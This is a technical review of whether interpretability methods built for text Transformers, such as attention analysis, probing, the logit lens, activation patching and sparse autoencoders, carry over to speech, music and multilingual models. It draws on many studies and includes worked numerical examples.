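# Do interpretability methods built for text Transformers work on speech, music and multilingual models?

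## What the methods assume, and how speech, music and multilingual models differ

A Transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, such as the words of a sentence, by letting each part draw on the others. Nearly all current language models, most speech recognisers and many music generators are Transformers. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside such a network. Its methods range from pictures of which words the network links together to experiments that alter its internal vectors while it runs.

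Researchers developed most of these methods on models of written English. *Represented but Ignored* (2026), a study of how audio-language models handle tone of voice, borrows three groups of tools (readouts of intermediate layers, interventions on internal vectors, and sparse features) and traces all three to text-only models. Speech, music and multilingual models share the Transformer architecture, so the code usually runs on them after modest changes. It is harder to tell whether the results mean the same thing as they do for English, because the methods rely on properties of English text that other kinds of data lack.

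### How a Transformer works

A Transformer works on a sequence of positions. In a text model, each position starts as a token, which is a word or a piece of a word, and the model converts the token into a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers. A stack of layers then updates the vectors. Each layer contains attention, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward network, which transforms each position separately. Both add their results to the existing vector instead of replacing it. Interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

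Attention consists of several heads that work in parallel, each with its own learned weights. From the vector at position i, a head computes a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The attention weight that position i gives to position j is

αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

where d is the length of the query and key vectors, and the sum runs over all positions that i can attend to. This is the softmax function, which turns arbitrary scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The head then passes the weighted sum Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ through an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at position i. If position 5 gives a weight of 0.7 to position 2 and 0.3 to position 4, it receives 0.7v₂ + 0.3v₄. The general name for this uptake of information from other positions is context mixing. The weights alone do not determine how much of it takes place, since a large weight on a value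 vector close to zero moves almost nothing.

An encoder lets every position attend to every other, including later ones. A decoder produces a sequence one token at a time, and each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Some models have both, and their decoders add a cross-attention step, whose keys and values come from the encoder. To choose the next token, a decoder multiplies its final vector by an output matrix. This gives each vocabulary entry a score, called a logit, and another softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

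### The models

A speech model starts from a sound wave, which a small convolutional network condenses into frames of about 20 milliseconds. One widely used family, wav2vec 2.0, has only an encoder. It first learns to pick the right content for each masked stretch of audio from a set of alternatives. Developers can then fine-tune it to transcribe speech, with an output layer that maps frames directly to characters. HuBERT is also an encoder, but for each masked stretch it predicts a label that an earlier round of the same model assigned.

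Whisper, OpenAI's multilingual speech recogniser, has an encoder for the audio and a decoder that writes the transcript. It learned from 680,000 hours of recordings. It works on 30 seconds at a time and pads anything shorter with silence, so its encoder always holds 1,500 frames. Qwen2-Audio, from Alibaba, is a large audio-language model, a newer type. *Beyond Transcription* (Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues, 2025) describes it as joining Whisper's encoder to a text language model and placing the encoded audio before the written prompt, so that one decoder handles both.

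Meta's MusicGen generates music as audio. A neural audio compressor, EnCodec, turns a recording into discrete codec tokens, a Transformer predicts the next tokens, and EnCodec's decoder turns the predictions back into a waveform. *SMITIN* (Koo, Wichern and colleagues, 2024) studied a version with 48 layers of 32 attention heads, or 1,536 in all. Symbolic music models work on notes instead of audio. Google's Music Transformer (2018) represents a piano performance as a list of events, such as pressing a key, releasing it, waiting, or changing loudness. A musician can read these tokens, so in this respect Music Transformer is closer to a text model than MusicGen is.

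Multilingual language models are text models that handle many languages with one vocabulary and one set of weights. BLOOM, for example, was released in 2022 and covers 46 natural languages. These models look like the easiest case, and researchers have tended to treat them that way. In their survey *Explainability and Interpretability of Multilingual Large Language Models*, Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2025) found that most studies apply existing methods to multilingual settings without much redesign.

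### The methods

The simplest method is to read the attention weights and look for a pattern. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention mechanisms, gives the standard example of BERT, an English text encoder. Some BERT heads link verbs to their direct objects and others link nouns to their determiners, with accuracy above 75%. Another well-known pattern is the induction head. When a text contains the sequence A B and later A again, an induction head at the second A attends to B, and the model predicts B as the next token.

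Feature attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to an output. For example, a classifier might label the review "The plot was not good" as negative with probability 0.9. If deleting "not" lowers that probability to 0.2, the word gets a score of 0.7. The scores of all the words form a saliency map. Other versions avoid deleting words by estimating each contribution from the gradient, which is the slope of the output with respect to each input.

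A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal vectors. To test whether MusicGen's heads respond to drums, Koo and colleagues ran three-second clips with and without drums through the model, recorded each head's output at the last time step, and fitted a logistic regression to it. High accuracy shows that a simple classifier can recover the property from the vector, but not that the model uses it, and a flexible probe can partly learn the task by itself. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) gives this weakness as the reason many researchers moved from probes to interventions.

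The logit lens applies the model's final output matrix to an intermediate vector, skipping the remaining layers. For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", the top-ranked candidate for the next token might be "the" after an early layer, "France" after a middle layer and "Paris" after a late layer. Glazer and colleagues use the logit lens to find a token's saturation layer, the earliest layer from which the top-ranked candidate stays the same through to the final layer.

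Activation patching is an intervention that Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe as three runs of the same model. In the clean run, the model receives "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher stores its internal vectors. In the corrupted run, it receives "The Colosseum is in". In the patched run, it receives the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher replaces one component's output with that component's output from the clean run. The following numbers are invented to show the arithmetic.

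| Run | Logit for "Paris" | Logit for "Rome" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Corrupted | 7 | 9 | −2 |
| Patched | 10.5 | 8 | 2.5 |

The patch moved the difference from −2 to 2.5, a gain of 4.5 out of the 6 points that separate the corrupted run from the clean one. The normalised score is therefore 4.5 / 6 = 0.75, where 1 means that this one component fully restores the clean behaviour and 0 means that it restores none of it. Repeating the patch for every head shows which heads matter for the difference between the two prompts. This is often the first step towards finding a circuit, the set of components that together carry out a behaviour.

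The conclusion a patch supports depends on its direction. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that copying clean vectors into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted vectors into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. If the output needs both component A and component B, restoring A alone changes nothing, even though corrupting A alone would break the behaviour. If either component is enough, restoring A alone brings the behaviour back, but corrupting A alone changes nothing. The choice of corrupted prompt also limits the conclusion. Swapping one landmark for another can reveal components that process the landmark, but not those that process the language of the sentence, because both prompts are in English.

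Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by setting it to zero, and measures the change in output. Some researchers use the component's average value instead, since zero has no special meaning inside the network. Ablation tends to understate a component's importance because other components can compensate for its removal. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which such backup components restored about 70% of the lost effect.

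Steering adds a chosen direction to the model's internal vectors to push the output towards a property. Koo and colleagues take the direction for drums from their drum probes. At each head, they add the probe's direction, multiplied by the normal spread of activations along it and by an adjustable strength. If drums then appear, this shows that the direction can influence the output, but not that the unmodified model uses it when generating a drum part.

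A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from the observation that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. It rewrites an internal vector x as a list of features,

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc),

and reconstructs the vector from them,

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec.

The W matrices and b vectors are learned, and σ is a function that leaves only a few features above zero. Training minimises the squared distance between x and x̂. *AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026) used SAEs with eight times as many features as the vector has entries and let 50 of them be active at a time. The small version of Whisper has vectors with 768 entries, so its dictionary has 6,144 features. Researchers then name a feature after the inputs that activate it, for example laughter or whispering.

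### Four assumptions that English text satisfies

The Eiffel Tower example works well because it meets four conditions. The input units carry meaning, and the output is a token that a person can read. Two inputs can differ in one name and still line up position by position. The model succeeds if it predicts the one correct next token. Speech, music and multilingual text make each of these conditions harder to meet, though to different degrees.

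#### Units that carry meaning

A 20-millisecond frame is shorter than most speech sounds and means nothing by itself. In *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers*, Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) studied words that sound alike in French recordings. A word in these recordings lasted 369 milliseconds on average and took up 19 frames. To measure how much one word attends to another, they ran a forced aligner, a program that matches a transcript to a recording and returns the start and end of each word. They converted these times into frame numbers and averaged the attention over all pairs of frames between the two words. Two 19-frame words give 361 pairs per head, where a text model may have a single number. Averaging over so many pairs can hide a strong link between two frames. If one frame gave half its attention to one other frame and all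 other pairs were zero, the average would be 0.5 / 361, or about 0.001.

The difference in unit size also distorts comparisons between speech and text. *Audio Token Attention Is Predictable Before the Language Model Runs* (2026) tested two models on the same passages in written and spoken form, and found that the written form received 7.5 to 9.2 times as much attention per token. Speech spreads the same words over many more tokens, so lower attention per token does not mean that the models neglect audio.

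Music adds parallel codes, because EnCodec describes each time step with several codebooks. The first gives a rough approximation of the sound, and each further one encodes the remaining error. A clip of t seconds, with c codebooks and r steps per second, has c × r × t codec tokens. The standard mono release of MusicGen has four codebooks and 50 steps per second, so ten seconds of music come to 4 × 50 × 10 = 2,000 tokens. These tokens don't correspond to individual notes or instruments, because EnCodec compresses the whole mixture at once. A drum hit and the bass note under it go into the same codes. Music also has no counterpart to the forced aligner, unless the researcher has the separate tracks or a score.

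In multilingual text the units are still pieces of words, but their size varies with the language. Tokenisers merge character sequences that are frequent in their training data, so well-represented languages get longer pieces. The difference between languages is easiest to see in a model that works on raw bytes, such as Google's ByT5. The English word "water" takes five bytes and its Hindi equivalent पानी takes twelve, because each Devanagari character needs three. A method that assigns an attribution score to each token therefore divides the Hindi word into more than twice as many units as the English one.

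#### Outputs that a person can read

The logit lens is informative only if a reader can interpret the tokens in the model's vocabulary. Whisper's decoder meets this condition because its vocabulary consists of pieces of text, but its encoder has no vocabulary. Glazer and colleagues therefore built a substitute, the Encoder Lens, which passes vectors from an intermediate encoder layer to the decoder and records the text it produces. This text depends on the decoder as well as the layer under study, and the decoder never received vectors from intermediate layers in training.

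In models that produce both speech and text, the lens can return codes for sound as well as words. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (2026) therefore adds up the probability on each kind of token. The text vocabulary is much larger than the speech vocabulary and could receive a higher total for that reason alone, so the study repeats the calculation with only the 200 top-ranked tokens. In MusicGen the readout would be a set of code numbers, none of which stands for "drums" or "minor key", so research on music generators has relied on probes and steering. Symbolic music models and multilingual text models have readable outputs, although a multilingual readout may be in a different language from the prompt.

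#### Pairs that stay aligned

Zhang and Nanda recommend making the corrupted prompt by swapping in a similar word of equal token length, so that position 4 in one run corresponds to position 4 in the other. Two recordings seldom line up this way, because "two" and "three" differ in duration, which shifts every later frame, and a speaker never says the rest of the sentence in quite the same way twice. In *Who Wins the Conflict?*, Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026) studied what audio-language models do when speech and text contradict each other. They synthesised their speech and did all patching in English so that each pair would have an identical structure. To compare the spoken and written versions of a prompt, they matched whole spans, because individual tokens had no counterparts.

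Glazer and colleagues use white noise as the reference input, so they do not need a matched sentence. Noise can be used with any recording, but it changes the words, the speaker and the room all at once. By Heimersheim and Nanda's reasoning, a patch from such a reference can show that a component matters for something in the recording, but cannot identify what that something is. In text models, Zhang and Nanda found that patching picked out different components when they corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the word vectors than when they swapped words. They suspect that the noise pushed the model into states it does not normally enter.

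Two versions of a music recording can be aligned in time more exactly than any two spoken sentences. Koo and colleagues used multi-track recordings, from which they could remove the drums without changing or shifting anything else. This advantage lasts only while the model processes existing audio, because two generated continuations soon diverge. In multilingual work, translations are the hard case because they change word order as well as token count, so a researcher has to decide which position in the French sentence corresponds to a given position in the English one.

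#### One correct next token

Computing the score of 0.75 in the worked example requires a right answer ("Paris") and a wrong one ("Rome"). A transcript has dozens of tokens, and the usual measure of its quality is the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words against a reference. This rate is a coarse measure of the effect of intervening on a single component, so researchers look for cases where the model makes a single choice. Mohebbi and colleagues used French words such as *livre* and *livres*, which differ only in spelling. Glazer and colleagues synthesised sentences, including one with "white lice" where the context suggests "white rice", and Cho and colleagues had their models choose between answers A and B. These cases give clean scores but cover only a narrow part of what the models do.

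A piece of music has no correct continuation. To judge whether steering added an instrument, Koo and colleagues measure the share of time steps at which the median output of their 16 most accurate probes exceeds a threshold. The steering direction comes from the same kind of probe, so a high share partly results from the method itself. Their separate subjective evaluation is more independent evidence.

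In multilingual text, there is often a single correct token, but it can be uninformative. The first byte of पानी is also the first byte of every other Devanagari letter, so a correct prediction from a byte-level model shows only that the model is about to write in Devanagari or a related script. Larger subword tokens reduce this problem but don't remove it, because the first piece of a long word may fit several words.

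### What it means for a method to hold

A paper that reports success with a method on speech or music may mean any of four things. The weakest is that the method runs, and even this can take some engineering. Cho and colleagues had to adapt a standard software library to accept continuous audio. *C³PO* (2026), a test of models that combine text, sound and images, had to switch off the fast attention code that such models normally use, because that code does not expose the attention weights. A method that runs may still give nothing usable. Aparin and colleagues tried SAEs on EnCodec's representations but left them out of the paper because the features were not sparse enough.

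A stronger claim is validity, meaning that the explanation identifies what the model relies on. Many papers call this faithfulness. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to a person. Two common tests of validity remove parts of the input. The researcher either deletes the parts that the explanation marks as important and expects the prediction to change, or keeps only those parts and expects the prediction to stay the same. These tests can disagree, and Yang and colleagues cite work in which explanations that did best on one measure could do worst on another. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) compares eight such criteria and argues that the concept is incompletely specified, so some disagreement would remain even with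 perfect measurement. A claim of validity therefore needs to specify the test used. Audio complicates the removal tests further because a recording with 369 milliseconds of silence cut into it may be unlike anything in the training data, whereas a sentence with one word missing is still ordinary text.

Reliability means that a method gives the same explanation when someone repeats the measurement under similar conditions, for instance on a model retrained from a different random start. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2025) found that standard attribution methods were generally unreliable on speech, except in word-based tasks with word-aligned perturbation. A reliable method is not necessarily valid, since a saliency map that always marked the first frame would be perfectly repeatable but useless. *XAI-Refine* (2026),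 a study of brain-age prediction from medical scans, likewise argues that agreement between training runs does not establish validity, and it separately checks each explanation against the model's behaviour. Disagreement between retrained models does not necessarily mean the method is at fault, because the models may rely on different parts of the input, in which case a valid method should give different explanations.

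The last meaning is that the finding itself carries over: a mechanism known from English text also appears in the new domain. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) uses the word "universality" for several models developing the same features and circuits. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five respects in which two mechanisms can correspond: they may do the same job, emerge at a similar point in training, sit at a similar depth, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy a similar region in the space of weights or activations. Two mechanisms can match in some of these respects and not in others. In English models of four sizes, Trott found that heads attending to the previous token emerged at about the same point in training across random starts, but their location varied more.

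*In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) scores every head for the induction pattern separately on speech tokens and on text tokens, which allows for the possibility that different heads produce the pattern in each. If a study of this kind found no induction heads for speech, that would not count against the method, because the speech model might work in another way.

### Comparisons across all three domains

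Running the same protocol on a speech model, a music model and a multilingual text model would directly test which methods carry over. Five targeted searches up to December 2026, four of the preprint server arXiv and one of the wider web, found no study that does this. The searches could have missed a paper that uses other terms, but the reviews are consistent with this result. Yang and colleagues call explanation frameworks that transfer between modalities an emerging topic and say that the field still needs standard benchmarks for them. *Music Circuit* (2026) describes the search for circuits in music generators as "largely unexplored".

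The nearest candidate is Aparin and colleagues' work on SAEs. They trained SAEs on about 2,800 hours of speech, music and environmental sound and sorted the resulting features by the kind of audio that activates them. But both of their models are speech encoders, so the music results show how a speech model represents music. Text appears only in a side comparison with SAEs from Google's Gemma.

Other studies cover two domains. Zhao, Koehn and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, looked for neurons that respond to emotion in speech across languages. Cho and colleagues found their circuits in English, then tested a remedy in eight languages. *C³PO* uses one procedure to measure how much attention goes to text, audio and images, but takes vocabulary readouts only at non-text positions.

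Controlled comparisons have started to appear within single domains. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) tests several measures on the same 21 language models, including a non-multilingual baseline, and *Faithful Is Not Interpretable* runs the same checks on seven audio encoders. To compare domains, readers have to compare results from separate papers. Patching in Whisper and steering in MusicGen differ in the intervention, the reference input and the measure of success, and any of these could explain what looks like a difference between speech and music.

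## Attention patterns observed in speech, music and different languages

An attention map shows one head's attention weights for one input. For a sequence of T positions, it is a T × T grid where row q shows how position q divides its attention. Early studies of BERT found that a few shapes recur in these maps. A diagonal line appears when positions attend to themselves or their neighbours, and a vertical stripe appears when many positions attend to the same one. Researchers later found the same shapes in speech and music models, but explaining them was harder because a stripe in a speech model falls on an audio frame instead of a word.

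### Three types of head in speech encoders

Yang, Liu and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Self-Attention of Self-Supervised Audio Transformers*, examined Mockingjay, a 12-layer speech encoder that learns by reconstructing masked stretches of audio. They trained three versions, with masks of three, six and nine frames. Each head produced a similar kind of map for every recording, so they could classify heads instead of single maps. Global heads spread their attention widely, vertical heads direct it to the same few frames from everywhere, and diagonal heads keep it close to the current frame. Three scores, each averaged over many recordings, measure these tendencies:

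G = (1/T) Σ_q H(A[q])

V = −H( (1/T) Σ_q A[q] )

D = −(1/T²) Σ_q Σ_k |q − k| A[q,k]

Here A[q] is row q of the map, and A[q,k] is the weight that position q gives to position k. H is entropy, which is 0 when all the weight is on one position and ln T when every position gets the same weight. G is the average entropy of the rows. V averages the rows before taking the entropy, so it is high only when the rows concentrate their weight on the same few positions. D penalises attention in proportion to the distance between q and k. Three artificial maps with five positions each show how the scores separate the types.

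| Map | G | V | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every position attends equally to all five | 1.61 | −1.61 | −0.32 |
| Every position attends only to position 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.24 |
| Every position attends only to itself | 0 | −1.61 | 0 |

The scores have different scales, so Yang, Liu and Lee ranked all heads on each score and assigned each head to the type for which it ranked highest.

Some diagonal heads produced attention maps with square blocks along the diagonal, whose edges seemed to line up with the boundaries between phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language. To check this, the researchers picked one such head from each model by eye and used its map to segment recordings with known boundaries. On a measure that penalises both missed and extra boundaries, the heads scored between 78.2 and 80.0, compared with 76.7 for standard spectral features. The result shows that such heads exist, but not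 how common they are.

Switching off the 24 most diagonal heads sharply reduced performance on reconstruction, phoneme classification and speaker recognition. Vertical heads mattered more than global ones for speaker recognition, and switching off either type improved phoneme classification.

Three types of attention head may be too few. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026), a later effort to group the attention maps of text models automatically, reports square structures with repeating diagonals. These fit the definition of a global head but look nothing like evenly spread attention.

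### Local attention at different depths

Zhang, Loweimi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Usefulness of Self-Attention for Automatic Speech Recognition with Transformers*, used a different measure of how closely attention follows the diagonal. For row i of a map with weights aᵢⱼ, they define centrality as

Cᵢ = 1 − Σⱼ aᵢⱼ |i − j| / maxⱼ |i − j|

and diagonality as the average centrality of all rows. In a map with five positions, a first row of (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) has centrality 1, (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) has 0, and (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) has 0.5. If all five rows are uniform, their centralities are 0.5, 0.53, 0.4, 0.53 and 0.5, which gives a diagonality of 0.49. A vertical stripe at position 3 scores 0.67 and one at position 1 scores 0.33, so a middling value does not reveal which shape produced it.

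In a speech recogniser with a 12-layer encoder, average diagonality, a measure of how closely attention stays near each position, rose from 0.58 in the lowest layer to 0.93 in the highest. Evenly spread attention over a long recording would score about 0.56, so the lowest layer had almost no preference for nearby frames. A position that attends only to itself takes in nothing from other positions, so Zhang and colleagues reasoned that the top layers might not need attention. They trained models with only feed-forward networks in those layers. Replacing the top two layers raised the character error rate from 3.5% to 3.6%, while replacing the top six raised it to 4.2%.

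In *On the Locality of Attention in Direct Speech Translation*, Alastruey, Ferrando and colleagues (2022) found that diagonality, the tendency of each position to draw on nearby ones, was very similar for translation and transcription, although translation might be expected to need wider context because word order changes and meaning matters more. They studied models that turn English speech directly into German, Spanish or Italian text. They measured the length of the vector that each position contributes to another, rather than raw attention weights, and included the copy that the residual stream carries forward. About 65% of the total came from the position itself, and most of the rest came from close by. However, the translation encoders started as transcription encoders, so they may have inherited some of this locality.

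The researchers then trained models in which layers 4 to 12 could attend only to a narrow window. For German, the windows were 5 to 21 positions wide, in sequences that averaged 166 positions. The German BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, was 22.49 with the windows and 22.53 without them, and the differences for the other two languages were equally small. Distant attention in those layers was therefore unnecessary for translation quality.

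The depth at which attention becomes local depends on the model's task. *Aligner-Encoders* (2025) describes a 17-layer encoder that must align audio with the output text by itself. One head's attention is strongly diagonal in layer 4, but in layers 14 and 15 all heads perform the alignment, moving information across the whole sequence. In Whisper, the alignment appears in the cross-attention between decoder and encoder. According to *NPUsper* (2026), content tokens attend to a short stretch of audio that moves forward as the transcript grows, while punctuation attends diffusely. The paper's system treats breaks in this movement as a sign that Whisper has invented words.

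### Phoneme relation maps

A vertical or global head can look like noise when the axes show only frame numbers. Yang, Liu and Lee therefore relabelled each frame with its phoneme and added up the attention from every phoneme to every other. They compared each total P′ with the share P_U that the same pair would receive from its frequency in the recordings alone:

P = (P′ − P_U) / P_U

If frames of "a" followed by silence make up 2% of all pairs and receive 3% of a head's attention, the score is 0.5. The score is positive when a pair's share of the attention is larger than its share of all pairs, and negative when it is smaller.

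Many heads had a recognisable preference. Some attended to silence, some to the same phoneme as the current frame, and some to the hissing sounds in "church", "judge", "see" and "she". Others avoided silence or particular sounds. The most strongly vertical heads focused on specific phonemes whatever the current frame contained. Heads that neglected a phoneme seemed to matter for speaker recognition, perhaps because ignoring silence leaves more attention for frames that contain the voice.

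Gopinath and Rodriguez (2024), in *Probing self-attention in self-supervised speech models for cross-linguistic differences*, used the same scores and maps to compare languages. They chose Turkish because it has vowel harmony, in which a suffix's vowel changes to match the word, so *el* becomes *elin* but *pul* becomes *pulun*. A model of Turkish might therefore link vowels some distance apart. They compared two versions of TERA, a 36-head successor to Mockingjay, one trained on about 100 hours of English and the other on about 100 hours of Turkish.

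The Turkish heads appeared less global than the English ones (average G of 4.49 against 5.56), more vertical (V of −5.85 against −6.92) and less diagonal (D of −0.25 against −0.12). These averages are weak evidence of a difference between the languages because the English clips were longer, as the paper notes. Entropy grows with the number of frames, and stretching the same pattern over clips 2.9 times as long would produce the gaps in G and V, which are both 1.07 (ln 2.9). Longer clips also bring D closer to zero for any head with a fixed reach.

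Length causes the same difficulty in comparisons of speech with text. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that accepts text, audio and video, on 100 exam questions in spoken and written form. In layers 7 to 21, it typically took 2.2 times as many tokens to cover 90% of the attention in the spoken version as in the written one. Once the study divided entropy by the logarithm of the prompt's length, the difference between speech and text was small for most heads.

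The phoneme relation maps showed no clear effect of vowel harmony. In both Turkish and English, phonemes attended mainly to themselves. This does not rule out an effect, because Gopinath and Rodriguez averaged the 12 heads of the last layer, which could hide a single head that tracks vowels. The Turkish phoneme labels were also noisy. A classifier reached 49.9% accuracy on them with the model's attention intact and 44.6% with all attention removed, compared with 71.5% and 39% for English.

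### The vertical stripes in wav2vec 2.0

Chen and Asgari (2021), in *Interpreting A Pre-trained Model Is A Key For Model Architecture Optimization*, averaged the attention heads in each of wav2vec 2.0's 12 layers and compared the resulting attention maps for six recordings. The maps for layers 2 to 5 and layer 12 were diagonal. Those for layers 6 to 11 had a diagonal crossed by vertical stripes, which means that a few frames received strong attention from the whole recording. In BERT, stripes fall mainly on special symbols, such as the marker at the start of a text, but wav2vec 2.0's input has no such symbols.

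Chen and Asgari considered the stripes abnormal. They argued that long-range links between sounds should connect particular regions, but most frames were far from the ones they attended to. Links in meaning did not explain the stripes either, since the words in a sentence are seldom all related to the same word. They suspected that the keys of the frames that many others attended to had become too large, possibly through overfitting.

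To avoid the stripes, they limited attention in selected blocks to 30 frames on either side and trained new models on 100 hours of speech. The table gives word error rates (%) for clear ("clean") and harder ("other") recordings, with and without a separate language model to correct the output.

| Restricted blocks | Clean, without | Other, without | Clean, with | Other, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
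| None | 23.94 | 42.66 | 8.33 | 24.82 |
| 2–5 | 24.06 | 43.73 | 9.34 | 29.46 |
| 6–11 | 19.22 | 39.69 | 7.90 | 27.15 |
| 2–12 | 19.10 | 40.54 | 7.49 | 25.41 |

Without the language model, restricting the striped blocks produced nearly all the gain, and restricting blocks 2 to 5 produced none. Chen and Asgari concluded that the improvement came mainly from avoiding the abnormal pattern. But with the language model, the restricted models did worse than the original on difficult recordings. The models were also new, trained on about a tenth of the 960 hours used for the model with the stripes. A narrow window may help when data are scarce, even if the stripes do no harm.

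### Attention sinks

Later research on text models offered another explanation. Each row of the map must add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no position is relevant. It often collects on a position that is always available, such as the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. A sink doesn't have to be a special symbol, and the stripes in wav2vec 2.0 fit this description, although the maps alone cannot confirm that they are sinks. *XLSR-Transducer* (2024) applies the idea to a recogniser that processes live speech in chunks, keeping the first few frames of the recording visible throughout to serve as a sink.

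Anand, Cappellazzo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs*, found attention sinks in a system that feeds audio from Whisper's encoder, and optionally video of the speaker's lips, into the text model Llama. Llama already had a sink at the start token, and others appeared during fine-tuning on tokens with little meaning, such as the markers around the audio. The internal vectors of these tokens pointed in almost the same direction as the start token's. The researchers removed the sinks by turning these vectors towards that of an ordinary neighbouring token, and created a new sink by turning an ordinary token's vector towards the start token's.

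They then added a training penalty for similarity to the start token. The penalty barely changed the word error rate when the system averaged every four audio frames into one (2.62% before, 2.61% after), but lowered it from 12.92% to 11.50% when the system averaged every 32. They infer that the extra sinks are harmful when informative tokens are scarce. They chose the strength of the penalty by its effect on performance, which somewhat favours the new method.

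The start-token sink seems to be useful. When Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026) suppressed it in Qwen2.5-Omni by setting the largest entry of its key to zero, accuracy on one video test fell from 65.8% to 61.3%. In *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, they explain that most positions attend to the sink, so its value vector acts as a shared bias added to all of them. The sink's keys were smaller than those of other tokens but pointed in the same direction as the queries. If wav2vec 2.0 works the same way, its stripes need not come from unusually large keys.

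Yoo and colleagues also found that a method for detecting sinks in one kind of model may not work in another. A criterion from text models, which looks for extremely large entries in a token's vector, typically picked out one token per layer. A criterion from vision-language models marked most tokens in the deeper layers as sinks, including those that showed the object in question. How much attention a head gave to the sink also did not predict the head's function. Removing one head that gave 76% of its attention to the sink improved results on both parts of a hallucination test, while removing another that gave 78% made both worse.

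In multilingual translation, attention sinks can hide the differences researchers are looking for. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (Mutisya and Mugane, 2026) studied the cross-attention of NLLB-200, Meta's model for 200 languages, as it translated English into Swahili, Kikuyu, Somali and Luo. Special tokens, almost entirely the end-of-sentence marker, received 78% to 87% of the attention. The actual words received only 9% to 17%, compared with 17% to 20% for German, Turkish, Chinese and Hindi. Setting the weights on markers and punctuation to zero and rescaling the rest to add up to 1 made attention, averaged over a sentence, much more even. Its similarity to a uniform distribution rose from 37% to 71%.

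The paper also reports differences between languages, such as an unusually wide spread for Somali, which it links to the language's verb-final word order. These differences need checking because the reported entropies, between 6.5 and 6.9 bits, seem too high. The sentences averaged 22.4 tokens, and the entropy of attention over that many tokens cannot exceed about 4.5 bits.

### Attention in music models

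Attention maps are easiest to read in symbolic music, where each token is a musical event. An appendix to *Music Transformer* (2018) shows attention as lines on a piano roll, a chart of pitch against time. In one generated piece, a left-hand note attends to the notes just before it and mostly to earlier left-hand chords. Such examples suggest the model picks up recurring structure, but they are single samples selected for display.

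*Multitrack Music Transformer* (2022) systematically measured how much attention each head gives to notes at a given musical distance. Two heads attended more to nearby beats, and the others to beats further back. Several gave extra weight to notes 4, 8, 12 or 16 beats away, which is the same position in an earlier bar if the music has four beats to the bar. Attention to MusicGen's codec tokens cannot be interpreted this directly, and Koo and colleagues used the outputs of the model's heads instead of their attention maps.

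Interpreting attention in audio models that analyse music requires an external reference, such as the beat. *Beat Transformer* (2022) multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers to trace how information moves through the model. In a hip-hop track, most of the attention lined up with the beats after three layers and followed longer sections after nine. The model was trained to find beats, so this is less surprising than it would be in a general music model. *Emergent musical properties of a transformer under contrastive self-supervised learning* (2025) examines a more general encoder and finds local attention in shallow layers and vertical lines across the whole attention map in deep ones. The paper interprets these lines as global attention, but the scores used for speech heads would class them as vertical, and some could be attention sinks.

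Attention maps can mislead when used to explain how a model tags music. *Visualizing and Understanding Self-attention based Music Tagging* (2019) found that attention highlighted the loud parts of a recording even when the correct tag was "quiet" or "no vocal". The map showed where the model attended, but not whether that passage counted for or against the tag. Determining that required changing the attention weights and observing each tag's score, which is a step towards measuring influence directly.

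### Agreement between language models

Individual heads are hard to compare across models because the number of layers and heads differs. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models*, started from attention rollout, which multiplies the average maps of all layers. At each layer it adds the identity matrix I for information that bypasses attention through the residual stream. With two layers,

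(A₂ + I)(A₁ + I) = I + A₁ + A₂ + A₂A₁

The terms A₁ and A₂ stand for paths with one attention step, and A₂A₁ for the path with two. Sinks dominate the full product, so rollout looks much the same for every text. The researchers therefore averaged the one-step, two-step and three-step paths separately.

The researchers trained an image classifier to recognise which text had produced a map, then tested it on maps from models it had not seen. For Qwen2-1.5B, it was right 28% of the time with full rollout, 53% with one-step maps and 77% with three-step maps. For ELECTRA-base, one-step maps did best, at 95%. Across models, a parser given only one-step maps found the word that another word depends on in 62% to 81% of cases. The similarity vanished when the researchers disturbed the models' weights, so training must have produced it. All 12 models work on text, and whether speech or music models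 agree in the same way remains open.

### Different attention, same behaviour

Even when averaged maps agree, a particular head's map may not reveal its algorithm. The clearest demonstration uses Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets, such as [()] but not ([)]. The obvious way to choose the next closing bracket is to look back to the last unmatched opening bracket, and earlier work found heads that seemed to do this.

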